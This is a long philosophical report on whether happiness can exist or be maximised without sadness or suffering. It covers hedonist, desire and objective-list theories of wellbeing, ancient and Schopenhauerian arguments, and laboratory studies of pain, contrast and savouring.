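# Whether happiness can be maximised without sadness, and how momentary and long-term wellbeing differ

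## What is being asked: happiness, sadness, wellbeing and maximising

Many people believe that happiness depends on suffering because, without bad times for contrast, good times would mean little or stop feeling good at all. Philosophers and psychologists use this idea, called the contrast thesis here, when they discuss pleasure, grief and the aims of public policy. If it is true, even the happiest possible life must include some sadness. The thesis combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

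The writer Louis Menand described in *The New Yorker* a pill that would relieve a mourner of sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite. It would leave his love for the dead person and his memory of them untouched, and let him feel today the way he would feel in six months anyway. Greenberg (2010) took up a reader's question about this pill on the website AskPhilosophers. If a stronger pill did the same for every loss, permanently, many people would probably refuse it. Power's *The End of Suffering* (2006) reports a poll for a BBC series in which 72% of respondents said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. But 81% wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth.

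The poll figures don't show people's reasons. Some may distrust drugs, or want their happiness to come from something real. But a common objection is that the pill would defeat itself, because happiness would eventually fade without sadness. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, argues that we would probably become desensitised to happiness if we felt nothing else, and that sadness in the right doses helps us value happiness more.

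### The words

Psychologists use "affect" to mean felt mood and emotion. Positive affect, such as joy, feels good, and negative affect, such as fear, feels bad. Pleasure is broader than positive affect because it includes any experience that feels good to the person having it, whether a good mood or a hot bath.

"Happiness" has two senses that writers often mix up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), it can mean a state of mind or a life that goes well for the person leading it. Someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what you want might say that Genghis Khan had a happy life, while someone who thinks an evil life is an impoverished one will disagree, even if they agree about what Khan felt. In this report, happiness means the state of mind, a predominance of positive over negative affect, unless a particular theory defines it otherwise. Kauppinen's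 *Virtue, Happiness, and Emotion* (2022) starts from a similar idea of happiness as something a person experiences. John Stuart Mill went further and defined happiness as "pleasure, and the absence of pain" (quoted in Sumner, 1996). Taken strictly, this definition implies that every pain reduces happiness, which is nearly the opposite of the contrast thesis.

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life, or part of a life, goes for the one who lives it. A gift to charity may be morally good and benefit others without being good for the giver. Wellbeing can also be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of someone in terrible agony that will never end, whose life is worse for them than no life at all.

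That leaves sadness and suffering, which the familiar saying treats as one thing. Sadness is a particular negative emotion, typically a response to loss. Suffering is negative experience, bodily or mental, that is bad enough for the sufferer to want it to stop. Much sadness is not that bad. Protasi (2015), in *The Value of Suffering*, recalls once loving books and films that made her burst into tears, though for the past decade she has avoided unsettling stories. Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, accepts that sadness can sometimes be pleasant. The philosopher Aaron Smuts doubts that this explains the appeal of painful art, because audiences so often describe such works as gut-wrenching and, on the whole, painful. Even if Smuts is right, a viewer who weeps but keeps watching does not obviously want the experience to stop, so she may be sad and in some pain without suffering in this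 sense.

Childbirth, which Pearce and Bastian discuss in *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (2020), is the opposite case. A woman in labour may be in agony and want it to end without being sad about anything. Injury does not always cause suffering either. During the Second World War, the physician Henry Beecher noticed that many badly wounded soldiers reported no pain. Bastian's explanation is that the wound meant going home.

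So a pill against sadness and a pill against suffering would be different pills. Someone could take the second and still cry at films.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Whether happiness and wellbeing are the same thing depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort answers to that question into three groups, following a scheme that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this scheme as now standard but argues against it.

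Hedonists about wellbeing hold that only pleasure makes a life go better for someone and only displeasure makes it go worse. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people in their own right, which can include pleasure alongside others such as friendship and knowledge.

The theories differ on how well a cheerful life goes when it is built on a deception. A man's wife and friends might only pretend to love him, but so well that he never finds out and enjoys his days as much as any loved man does. A hedonist has to conclude that his life goes just as well for him as it would if they did love him. A desire theorist will point out that he wanted to be loved, not merely to believe it, so one of his central desires is unfulfilled. On an objective list that includes friendship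 or knowledge, he lacks something good whether or not he would mind.

Robert Nozick's "experience machine" of 1974 takes the same case to its limit. The machine would give its user any experiences he liked for the rest of his life, such as writing a great novel, without his knowing that he was on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. This does not quite refute hedonism, though many readers have thought it does. Hedonists can reply that our distrust of the machine is a useful habit, because people who value real activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly. Hedonism can therefore explain the intuition without granting that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing counts this as the hedonist's best line of defence and warns against dismissing the theory after a quick run-through of the thought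 experiment.

How we judge the stronger pill depends heavily on which theory of wellbeing we choose. On hedonism, removing an unpleasant sadness is a gain unless it reduces pleasure elsewhere. A desire theorist will ask whether the mourner wants to grieve, and some mourners do. An objective list might include responding to a loss as it deserves, in which case a widow who feels nothing at the funeral has missed something, even if she has a pleasant day. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. *The Value of Unhappiness* (2016) asks the sharper question of whether it is necessarily better to be Socrates satisfied than Socrates dissatisfied. Only someone who thinks there is more to wellbeing than happiness has much reason to doubt that it is.

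### Four claims in one saying

Someone who says that happiness requires suffering may mean any of four things.

The boldest claim is that happiness without suffering is logically impossible for any creature, just as there can be no creditor without a debtor. A single coherent description of a happy being that never suffers would refute it, even if no such being has ever lived.

On the epistemic version, a being like that could exist but could not recognise or appreciate its own happiness. In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), the psychologist Brock Bastian leans this way when he asks how we would know what pleasure is if we experienced nothing else. Appreciating happiness would take very little suffering, however. In his debate with the philosopher David Pearce, Bastian allows that people can learn what it is like to lack a good thing by observing others, so someone could appreciate her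 luck without having had any bad luck herself.

The psychological version of the claim is that minds like ours could not feel happiness, or could not go on feeling it, without suffering to compare it with. In Bastian's example, a bather enjoys the heat of a Jacuzzi at first, enjoys it less as the body adapts, and enjoys it again after jumping into a cold pool. The neurobiologist Indira Raman makes the more general point in ArtsJournal's *Unhappiness Isn't Just Inevitable, It's Indispensable* that our brains judge how things are now by how they were a moment ago. The cold pool provides a contrast but is hardly suffering. Two of Raman's examples, a transient chill and the hunger before a meal, are also mild, and only the third, a period of near-despair, is plainly suffering.

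Finally, there is an instrumental claim that the causes of happiness depend on suffering. Pain keeps hands off hot stoves, and fear keeps people out of traffic. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, advises running from any pill that would make you permanently happy, because emotion is a compass and a compass stuck on north is worthless. The same page contrasts this with a passage from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, in which pleasure alone, in its various degrees, seems sufficient to move creatures to look after themselves. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) builds a programme on that thought, proposing to re-engineer living things so that "gradients of bliss" guide them as pain does now. Both sides can accept that happiness without suffering is conceivable, but they disagree about what could replace suffering as a guide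 to behaviour.

Writers often switch between these claims, though each needs its own evidence. The Prindle Institute's reply to the pill makes two of them in consecutive sentences, a psychological claim about becoming desensitised and an epistemic claim about valuing happiness more.

Bastian claims that when we reduce our pain we are just as likely to reduce our pleasure. The best experimental evidence he offers supports a narrower conclusion. Researchers at Ohio State University gave 167 undergraduates either 1,000 milligrams of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, waited an hour, and had them rate forty pictures from −5, extremely negative, to +5, extremely positive. The students who took the painkiller gave less extreme ratings to both unpleasant and pleasant pictures, and the difference was largest for the most extreme pictures. Their judgements of how much blue a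 picture contained did not change, so the drug had not simply dulled perception. The result shows that one drug blunts both kinds of reaction, which suggests that they share some mechanisms, but a different drug might not blunt both. Everyone in the study had experienced suffering, so it did not test whether a person who had never suffered could feel, or recognise, happiness, and it has no bearing on the logical claim.

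Pearce's favourite counterexample is a rat with an electrode in its reward circuitry, which will press a lever to stimulate itself for days, apparently without getting bored. Pearce observes that the rat needs no contrasting "low" to appreciate the "high". If the pressing is a sign of pleasure at all (it might show only craving), this counts against the psychological version, at least for rats. But the rat had an ordinary rat's life before the experiment, so the experiment doesn't test a life without suffering. Power also notes that such rats neglect food, drink and sleep and keep pressing until they collapse, which is fairly good evidence for the instrumental version.

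If the logical claim were true, no one could feel, notice or cause happiness without suffering. But facts about human adaptation, however solid, can't establish the logical claim, because they concern human nervous systems, which Pearce proposes to change.

### Maximising, proxies and trade-offs

To maximise a quantity is to choose an available option where it is at least as large as in any other. If *W(a)* is the wellbeing that option *a* would bring, then *a\** maximises wellbeing when *W(a\*) ≥ W(a)* for every available *a*. In the standard version of their theory, utilitarians hold that morality requires only this, with *W* summed over everybody. The quantity to be maximised is called the objective, whether a person, a government or an automated system pursues it.

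Whether maximising happiness means accepting some sadness depends on which lives are available. Suppose, for illustration, that pleasure and displeasure come in units and that the objective is to maximise pleasure minus displeasure. (Whether such sums make sense is disputed.) Life A has 10 units of pleasure and no displeasure, a balance of 10. Life B has 15 units of pleasure and 3 of displeasure, a balance of 12. If those are the only choices, maximising happiness means choosing B, despite its sadness. If a life C with 15 units of pleasure and no displeasure is also available, there is no longer a reason to accept the sadness.

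Most versions of the contrast thesis imply that C is unavailable. On the logical version, C is impossible for anyone. On the psychological version, it is unavailable to us because of how our minds work, and on the instrumental version, it is unavailable as long as suffering serves purposes that nothing else can. On the epistemic version, C might well be available, but the person living it would not know how good it was.

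Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, because you can get more of one good (pleasure) only by accepting less of another (freedom from displeasure). Trade-offs are common in ordinary life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a highly paid job many miles from friends and family. But a trade-off depends on the available options, and a new option can remove it, as C does. If the same employer opens an office near the worker's friends and family, the worker can have the high salary and still be close to them.

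People rarely observe wellbeing directly, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Economists have used money to measure the satisfaction of preferences. Health planners count "quality-adjusted life years", roughly years of life weighted by health, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well being* lists among the common indicators of welfare. *Happiness and ethical inquiry* (Haybron, 2001) argues that happiness is central to wellbeing, though not sufficient for it, and sometimes serves as a proxy for it. A proxy is useful only while it rises and falls with the thing it stands for. For example, salary is a fair guide to how well a worker is doing, but it stops being one when he takes a distant job because it pays more.

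An objective can also be wrong from the start. Parfit imagined a free, plentiful and highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for itself every morning. Addicts who go without it suffer severely. An addict with a steady supply satisfies one extra strong desire every day, so anyone maximising the number and strength of satisfied desires has a reason to hand out the drug. Yet hardly anyone thinks the drug makes the addict's life better.

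Momentary wellbeing is how well things go for someone at one time, and lifetime wellbeing is how well their whole life goes. A visit to the dentist lowers momentary wellbeing for an hour but probably raises lifetime wellbeing. Some philosophers think a life is more than the sum of its moments, because a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even when the totals match. How satisfied people say they are with their lives also differs from how they feel on a given afternoon. Menand's pill would spare a mourner six months of bad moments, and he would end up in the same place, but adding up the moments may not settle whether his life as a whole would have gone better.

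## Whether happiness could exist or be noticed without suffering

In Plato's *Phaedo* (2006 translation), Socrates sits in prison on the last day of his life, rubbing the leg that his jailers have just unchained. He remarks on how oddly pleasure is related to pain, its apparent opposite. A person does not feel both at the same time, he says, yet anyone who pursues and catches one is "almost always" forced to take the other too, as if they shared a single head. He thinks Aesop could have made a fable of this, in which a god fails to end a war between pleasure and pain and fastens their heads together. Socrates' own example is his leg, which hurt from the chain and now feels pleasure after the pain.

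Socrates' claim resembles the contrast thesis but is weaker. He describes pain followed by pleasure, and "almost always" leaves room for exceptions. Phaedo, who narrates the dialogue, has just said that he felt an unusual mixture of pleasure and pain that day, so the two can apparently also occur together.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus dropped the "almost always" and treated the remark as true without exception. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), quotes his reply to critics who thought that a world governed by providence would contain no evils. Chrysippus said that nothing is more foolish than to suppose that good could exist without evil, since they are opposites, and no opposite is conceivable without something to oppose it. He applied this to happiness and unhappiness and to pleasure and pain, and cited Plato for the claim that taking away one removes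 both.

### The argument from opposites

The logical version of the contrast thesis needs only two premises.

1. Happiness and suffering are opposites.
2. Opposites exist only together.
3. So there is no happiness without suffering.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

The first premise is true in a loose sense, but some opposites, such as hot and cold, have something between them, while others, such as true and false, do not. In Plutarch's *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, a dialogue attacking the Stoics, a speaker points out that good and evil have something in between. The Stoics taught that many things are neither good nor bad, so nature could contain good things and indifferent things and no evil at all. A dull afternoon seems to lie between happiness and suffering in the same way. Bain and Brady ask whether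 pleasant and unpleasant experiences lie on one dimension or two, and whether neutral experiences separate them. The answer makes little difference here, because even if there is a single scale with no neutral point, a creature could spend its whole life on the upper part.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Plutarch mocked. He pointed out that a choir can sing in tune without a bad singer in it, and that by Chrysippus's reasoning, Achilles would have owed his fine hair to the baldness of Thersites. The Stoics also believed that fire would one day consume the world, leaving no evil and everyone wise, so their own doctrine allowed for good without evil.

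In *Evil and Omnipotence*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1955) examines the defence that God could not have made good without evil, and offers an explanation for why the premise looks plausible. Some words, such as "taller", are relative. If "great" means "greater than something else", then nothing can be great unless something is small, and a campaign to promote greatness and abolish smallness would defeat itself. But if "great" means "of at least a certain size", everything could be great at once.

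A felt quality such as happiness is like the second kind of greatness. Suppose *h(t)* is how good a person feels at time *t*, with zero as neutral and negative numbers for feeling bad. She is happy at *t* if *h(t) > 0*, which concerns only that moment. She is happier at *t* than at an earlier time *s* if *h(t) > h(s)*, which requires a second moment for comparison but not a bad one. A life that alternates between 5 and 8 has happier and less happy moments but never drops below zero. So the argument fails even if we treat happiness as entirely relative.

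Mackie also doubts the fallback argument that every quality needs its logical opposite, so that red things can exist only if some things are not red. He suggests that if everything were red, we would not notice redness or have a word for it, but everything would still be red. The supposed rule is about our language and thought and doesn't limit what can exist. Similarly, people in a world where everyone was always content might never coin the word "content", but they would still be content. Besides, the logical opposite of happiness is only the absence of happiness, which doesn't require suffering, since a stone is neither happy nor suffering.

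Even if the rule that a quality needs an opposite is sound, Mackie observes that a universe that was red except for one minute speck would satisfy it, so a minute dose of evil ought to be enough as a counterpart to good. Plutarch made a similar point about vice. The Spartans taught their young men sobriety by showing them two or three drunken helots (serfs), and he thought one or two examples of vice might likewise have been enough, though the world contains vastly more. On this reasoning, a single stubbed toe could serve as the counterpart to all the happiness there will ever be. The suffering could also be someone else's, since nothing in the argument requires it to occur in the same life as the happiness. The logical version of the argument therefore doesn't support refusing a pill against grief on the ground that happiness needs its opposite, because other people's grief would be enough.

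Some goods, such as relief from pain, require suffering by definition. Mackie calls goods of this sort "second order", and his examples include sympathy with suffering, heroism in the face of danger and, in the crudest version, happiness heightened by contrast with misery. A world without misery would lack these goods but would still have ordinary happiness, which Mackie classes as a first-order good. Whether the loss would matter depends on whether sympathy and heroism are valuable in themselves or only because they reduce misery. Mackie also notes that there are corresponding second-order evils, such as cruelty and callousness.

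### Noticing and appreciating

Mackie's reply to the logical version concedes something to the epistemic one, because he says we would not have noticed if God had made everything good. The epistemic version generalises this by claiming that recognising happiness requires a comparison, that the comparison must be with suffering, and that the suffering must be one's own. Each of these steps can be challenged.

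Babies are a problem for the view that happiness needs to be recognised. They have no concept of happiness and cannot judge that today is going better than yesterday, yet hardly anyone concludes that they are never happy. Sweet tastes produce smiling as an innate reflex, according to Leknes and Tracey, and similar reactions occur across a range of species. A baby tasting something sweet for the first time does not need to remember anything bitter to smile. However, a reflex smile does not prove pleasure, and babies cry a great deal, so no infant is an example of someone who has never suffered.

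The baby lacks appreciation, in the sense of knowing that it is well off and valuing that fact. How much this matters depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist will care only if appreciation brings more pleasure, while an objective list might include understanding one's own good fortune.

An adult could recognise happiness by comparing it with a neutral state. Plato seems to have thought so, despite the passage about the leg. In Shaw's reading of the *Philebus* and *Republic* in *Plato on Pleasure and Pain*, Socrates places a neutral state between pleasure and pain and insists that some pleasures are pure, meaning unmixed with pain. One example is learning, because ignorance does not hurt in itself, though reflecting on it can hurt when we need the knowledge. A student who suddenly understands a proof can tell that this is better than the previous five minutes, even if those were merely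 uneventful.

Plato also thought that pain distorts our judgement of pleasure. Shaw explains that, for Plato, contrast with pain makes a pleasure seem larger than it is, much as a colour looks brighter against a contrasting background. A hungry man may overrate his dinner because he compares it with his hunger. If that's right, suffering makes us worse at judging what happiness is worth. But this assumes that a pleasure can feel bigger than it is, and many hedonists would say that a pleasure is exactly as big as it feels. On their view, hunger makes the dinner more pleasant and doesn't merely help the diner recognise the pleasure, which would support the psychological version.

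It is also not obvious that the comparison must be with something one has experienced. Plutarch supposed that the gods enjoy perfect health and yet understand fever and pleurisy. The Stoics held that ordinary people have plenty of evils and no real good, but still expected them to understand goodness and happiness. Plutarch asked why, if people can understand good without having any, they can't understand evil without undergoing it. Bastian also concedes that people can learn what it is like to lack a good thing by watching others. Novels and films let them learn this from people they will never meet.

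The best answer to Plutarch is that a person who had never felt any pain would not really understand the novel. Words like "agony" might mean to her roughly what "scarlet" means to someone blind from birth. This is probably partly right. But to appreciate her own life, she only needs to know that other conditions are worse and that people try hard to escape them, and she can learn this without knowing how those conditions feel. If she did need some first-hand experience of pain, minor childhood injuries such as grazed knees would presumably be enough, and these are much less severe than bereavement or depression.

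### Past adversity and savouring

People who have suffered more may still tend to appreciate good things more. Psychologists study appreciation as savouring, which *Current Progress and Future Directions for Theory and Research on Savoring* defines as the capacity to attend to, appreciate and enhance positive experiences.

The largest relevant study is by Croft, Dunn and Quoidbach (2014), in *From Tribulations to Appreciation*. They gave 14,986 adults (the count reported in HuffPost's *New Study Says There's An Upside To Experiencing Hardship*) a list of adverse events, such as divorce or the death of a loved one, and asked which they had experienced and whether they had dealt with each emotionally or were still struggling with it. Participants also responded to six pleasant scenarios, such as gazing at a waterfall or going on a hike. People who had dealt with more adversity in the past reported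 a greater capacity for savouring, while those still struggling reported less.

The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and in a sample this large even a very small difference would be statistically detectable. A more serious problem is that cause and effect could run the other way. Participants decided for themselves whether they had "dealt with" a divorce, and people who are good at enjoying small things may find it easier to get over one. Their savouring would then explain their recovery, without the divorce having taught them to savour. The scenarios also measured how people say they respond to pleasant things, which may differ from how much they enjoy a real waterfall.

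Taken at face value, the result supports a weaker form of the epistemic version, that adversity can help people appreciate good things once it is over. It does not show that adversity is necessary, because the study compared people with more and less adversity and did not find that those with little were unable to savour anything. The finding about people who were still struggling also matters for anyone tempted to recommend hardship, because all past adversity was once current. To know whether a divorce increases savouring overall, we would have to weigh the later gain against the loss during the bad years, which we cannot do with a single survey.

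Later support is limited. *Those Who Struggle Savor* (Abbaszadeh, Lim and DeSteno, 2017), a conference poster, reported that people with severe past adversity enjoyed chocolate more when they felt grateful. This fits the earlier finding but suggests that gratitude is part of the explanation. The evidence is weak because it comes from a poster abstract that gives no sample size.

### Pain and later pleasure

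Experiments on physical pain can give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can decide who feels pain. *The Positive Consequences of Pain* (Bastian, Jetten and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this research and described three ways pain may lead to pleasure. Pain can provide a contrast for what follows, heighten the senses, and make people feel entitled to a treat.

The most striking evidence for contrast comes from *The importance of context*, an experiment by Siri Leknes and her colleagues. They gave people the same moderately painful stimulus in two situations. In the control situation, participants rated their feelings about it at −0.8 on average. When the moderate pain came in place of a much worse one, the average rose to +2.3, and participants on average rated even the sensation itself as pleasant. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about sixteen people, so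 the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Participants also reported more dread beforehand when the worse pain was possible (5.7 against 2.7). They did not receive the worse pain on the occasions when they welcomed the moderate one, so expecting worse pain was enough to create the contrast.

A second line of work uses chocolate. Bastian, Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *Gustatory pleasure and pain*, found that people enjoyed chocolate more after a painful task than after a similar painless one. According to *Gaining the Upper Hand?*, one group held a hand in ice water for 90 seconds and the other in room-temperature water, and both then ate a chocolate biscuit. A follow-up study suggests that contrast with the pain was not the only cause, because the end of pain made a range of tastes more intense, including unpleasant ones. Contrast alone would make the next experience seem nicer, but it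 would not strengthen unpleasant tastes. Bastian and colleagues' review explains such effects by arousal and attention, and pain is surely not the only thing that can increase arousal.

The third route, entitlement, can be seen in what people choose. In an opinion article republished by the University of New South Wales (UNSW), Bastian describes offering people either a chocolate or a highlighter pen. Of those who had felt no pain, 74% took the highlighter, compared with 40% of those who had just had a hand in ice water. Bastian, Jetten and Stewart (2013), in *Physical Pain and Guilty Pleasures*, found that pain led people to reward themselves only when the situation made the pain seem unjust. This suggests that people in the ice-water group took the chocolate because they felt they were owed it. Their choice doesn't show that the chocolate gave them more pleasure.

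In *Do People Eat the Pain Away?*, a separate team (Darbor, Lench and Carter-Sowell, 2016) found something similar. People ate more cheesecake after a painful experience than after a painless one. This is not quite a replication, because the team measured how much people ate, not how much they enjoyed it, and had predicted the result for a different reason, that sweet food dulls pain. *Gaining the Upper Hand?* still describes research on the positive consequences of pain as sparse.

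There is decent evidence that a short, sharp pain can heighten the pleasure that comes straight after it, which is a modest form of the psychological version. This does little to support the epistemic version, because a biscuit tasting stronger after pain doesn't show that the pain taught anyone what happiness is. Bastian goes much further in the UNSW article, writing that we "need pain to provide a contrast for pleasure" and that life without it becomes dull. The experiments can't support this, because the people who put their hands in room-temperature water also ate biscuits, and nothing in the results suggests that they got no pleasure from them.

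Bastian and colleagues are more careful in the review itself. They do not try to weigh the benefits of pain against its harms, and they note that most of the evidence on pleasure comes from brief pain in laboratories or from activities such as running. They think chronic pain is unlikely to have comparable benefits, because the sufferer can never be sure that it is over. Excluding chronic pain leaves out a lot of suffering. *Inter-subject variability of pleasant pain relief using a data-driven approach* cites estimates that between 18% and 34.5% of people in the United States live with it.

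People can also enjoy a piece of chocolate more without any pain, for example by paying attention to it. Gregory (2021) cites earlier work in which people got more positive emotion from eating candy by taking the time to immerse themselves in the experience.

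## Whether happiness is only relief from suffering

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) held that wanting is a kind of pain and that pleasure is only the end of that pain. Even someone who enjoys a piece of chocolate with no apparent pain beforehand was, on his view, already suffering because she wanted it. If he is right, happiness needs suffering for a deeper reason than contrast, because happiness is only relief from suffering.

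### Schopenhauer's argument

The argument comes from *The World as Will and Representation*, first published in 1818. Simmons, in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, quotes the central passage, which has roughly these steps.

1. Every pleasure is the satisfaction of a desire.
2. To desire something is to feel the lack of it, which is painful.
3. Satisfaction ends the desire, and the pleasure ends with it.
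4. So pleasure is never more than release from a pain.

Schopenhauer therefore calls happiness "negative", meaning that it is only the absence of suffering. He calls pain "positive" because we feel it directly. Psychologists use "negative" differently, with "negative affect" referring to feelings that are unpleasant.

Schopenhauer supports this with what people notice. A toothache gets our attention at once, but we can go for years without noticing that our teeth don't hurt. He thought the same of health, youth and freedom, which we appreciate only after losing them. Simmons reconstructs this as an inference to the best explanation. If these goods were positive, we ought to feel them while we have them, and since we don't, they are probably absences.

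Schopenhauer thought that getting everything we want would not help for long, because boredom would follow. He considered boredom a serious evil and said that states take public measures against it, as they do against famine. In *The Negative Ontology of Happiness*, Gallegos defends Schopenhauer's conclusion and counts boredom as a kind of suffering, alongside striving and pain.

The best a person can hope for, then, is to be free of both pain and boredom. Bather Woods, in *The Standard Interpretation of Schopenhauer’s Compensation Argument for Pessimism*, quotes a later work in which Schopenhauer describes this state as earthly happiness and everything beyond it as a "chimera". We should therefore never accept pain, or even the risk of it, in exchange for pleasure. (Schopenhauer also held that no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering.)

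If Schopenhauer is right that happiness is only relief from suffering, maximising happiness means minimising suffering. Let *s(t)* be how much a person suffers at time *t*, where zero means not at all. On this view, her wellbeing at that moment is *−s(t)*, which can never rise above zero. Pleasure adds nothing further, so a life with 15 units of pleasure and 3 of displeasure is worse than a life with 10 units of pleasure and no displeasure. Removing the 3 units would make the two lives equally good.

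Schopenhauer's view makes pleasure depend on suffering, but it gives no reason to keep any suffering, because relief only returns a person to the state she would have been in if nothing had hurt. The pleasure of scratching a mosquito bite, for example, is no reason to get bitten. Someone who accepts Schopenhauer's view should probably take the pill against grief.

### The thirsty drinker and the neutral state

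Plato already knew much of this argument. In the *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Socrates gets his opponent Callicles to agree that all desire is painful and that drinking when thirsty is pleasant. A thirsty man who is drinking must therefore feel pleasure and pain at once. Socrates then points out that the thirst and the pleasure also stop together. He uses this to argue against hedonism. People gain and lose good and bad things in turn, like health and disease, so if pleasure and pain come and go together, pleasure cannot be the same as the good.

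The example of the drinker fits Schopenhauer's first three steps well but is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. The drinker feels pleasure while he is still thirsty, so the pleasure cannot be the absence of thirst. It seems to accompany the *fall* in *s(t)*, and it disappears when *s(t)* reaches zero. Bather Woods borrows a distinction from the followers of Epicurus to separate the "kinetic" pleasure of quenching a thirst from the "static" pleasure of having quenched it. Schopenhauer's word "happiness" covers both. Only the kinetic pleasure requires an earlier lack, since a person could be free of thirst without ever having been thirsty. Callicles compared the life of a man who has taken his fill and feels neither joy nor pain to that of a stone.

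Erginel (2019) traces the idea that pleasure is a return to a natural balance through four of Plato's dialogues. Most scholars take Plato to mean that pain occurs only while the balance is being destroyed. Erginel argues that pain requires only that the balance is missing, which explains how a thirsty person can still be in pain while drinking restores it.

Plato thought the balanced state was neutral rather than pleasant. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that people coming out of pain mistake a neutral state for pleasure. The same state can seem painful to someone who has just stopped enjoying himself, and it cannot really be both. Plato's *Philebus* (1925 translation) draws a comparison with metals. If one thing is gold, another silver and a third neither, calling the third gold or silver does not make it so. Likewise, a life without pain or joy is neither pleasant nor painful.

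Epicurus, writing after Plato, recognised only two states, pleasure and pain, and called freedom from pain the limit of pleasure. Lukas Gloor quotes a letter in which Epicurus says that we need pleasure only when its absence hurts us. Daily Philosophy's *Reading Epicurus* gives the example of a diner who, once he is no longer hungry, is as happy as he can be, whether he ate caviar or plain rice. The taste adds only variety. Like Schopenhauer, Epicurus thought wellbeing has a ceiling, but he was much more hopeful about reaching it. He thought people could do so by keeping only the desires that are easy to satisfy, whereas Schopenhauer expected boredom to set in.

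### Pleasures that nobody was waiting for

Plato also gave some of the best counterexamples to Schopenhauer's first premise. In the *Philebus*, Socrates mentions thinkers who hold that all pleasures are refuges from pain, and he explains how they might have come to this view. They study the most intense pleasures to learn what pleasure is, and these often follow a strong need, as when a feverish patient gets a drink. But the most intense pleasures may not represent the rest.

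Besides learning, Plato has Socrates list other "pure" pleasures, including those of colours, simple shapes, clear notes and smells. People enjoy these even though their absence is "unfelt and painless". A man walking past a bakery, for example, may enjoy the smell of bread without having missed it beforehand. Simmons adds the cases of someone who wakes from a peaceful sleep to beautiful music and someone who likes a food he had no wish to try.

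Unexpected good news causes the same difficulty. Schopenhauer discussed people who die of shock at a sudden stroke of luck. He thought this happened when long misfortune had reduced their demands on life to almost nothing, so that they had no existing desire to absorb the shock. He still insisted that their joy only removed a pain. Bather Woods points out that Schopenhauer's explanation commits him to conceding that people can feel a pleasure they had not previously desired.

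A defender can reply that the person lacked something without noticing. Plato would partly agree, since he seems to have thought that even a pure pleasure fills some lack. But an unfelt lack is not suffering, because suffering is an experience. The reply also contradicts Schopenhauer's claim that lack is what we feel directly. If filling an unnoticed lack is enough for pleasure, pleasure can occur without suffering.

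Bather Woods has a better reply on Schopenhauer's behalf, which gives up the first premise as stated. He suggests that pleasure requires comparing one's present state with some deprivation, which need not have happened. Schopenhauer borrowed an example from the Roman poet Lucretius, in which a person safely on land sees a ship in trouble at sea and enjoys not being aboard. She may never have been in a storm. Similarly, someone who takes pleasure in an old achievement may really be glad that she did not fail.

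This version is hard to refute because people might have lacked any good thing they enjoy, so a defender can always claim that they had its absence in mind. If the theory would fit any pleasure people could report, it gains no support from fitting the ones they do report. It is testable only if it requires people to actually be thinking of the absence of what they enjoy. A baby who smiles at its first sweet taste would then be a counterexample, if the smile is a sign of pleasure, since the baby can hardly be imagining going without sweetness.

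### Desires that are pleasant to have

Callicles should have resisted the second premise, that all desire is painful, but he grants it with hardly any argument and asks Socrates not to question him further. Hunger after two days without food is painful, but an appetite on the way to a good restaurant usually isn't. Some people put off eating during the day to enjoy their dinner more. A reader halfway through a detective story wants to know who the murderer is but would be annoyed if someone told her.

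The sociologist Georg Simmel made a similar objection to Schopenhauer, writing that "the hope for happiness turns into the happiness of hope". Bather Woods replies that a person who confidently expects something good already feels protected from going without it, and enjoys that feeling. People who merely hope often overestimate their chances, so the same explanation can cover them. But he admits that Schopenhauer's theory may not explain someone who buys a lottery ticket, knows that she will almost certainly lose, and enjoys hoping anyway. He suggests that she may be appreciating the good that winning could do her, but this does not imply that her desire hurts.

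Gallegos might classify these desires as suffering because they are forms of striving. This would make the premise true by definition, but the conclusion would be much less alarming, because a life full of suffering in this broad sense, which includes looking forward to dinner, may still be very pleasant.

### Whether pleasure ends when desire does

The third premise seems true of drinking, but less so of listening to music. A listener who is enjoying a song has what she wants and goes on wanting it until the song finishes. Simmons similarly points out that he savours each bite of a good meal and doesn't just reflect afterwards on how good it was. Bather Woods answers that the diner keeps his pleasure going by continuing to think of his earlier hunger, and that savouring may consist in this. That could be true of some diners, but others presumably savour a meal by thinking about the food.

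Bather Woods also asks why we have to direct our attention to good things to enjoy them, when pains get our attention without any effort. The difference is real, but it has other possible explanations. An animal that ignores an injury may die, while one that ignores a pleasant view loses very little, so we would expect pain to be more insistent even if pleasure were just as positive. There are also exceptions. Beecher's wounded soldiers show that pain doesn't always get our attention, and a catchy tune can distract someone who is trying to work.

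Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that pleasure is *nothing but* the end of a desire. A candle flame needs oxygen and goes out when the oxygen runs out, but the flame is not an absence of oxygen. Gallegos considers a similar objection, that Schopenhauer has only explained how happiness works. He replies with the case of a man who feels uneasy when alone and blames a thing called "no-people". The man's unease is real, but its cause is only a lack of company. Gallegos thinks happiness is similarly just our name for a lack of suffering.

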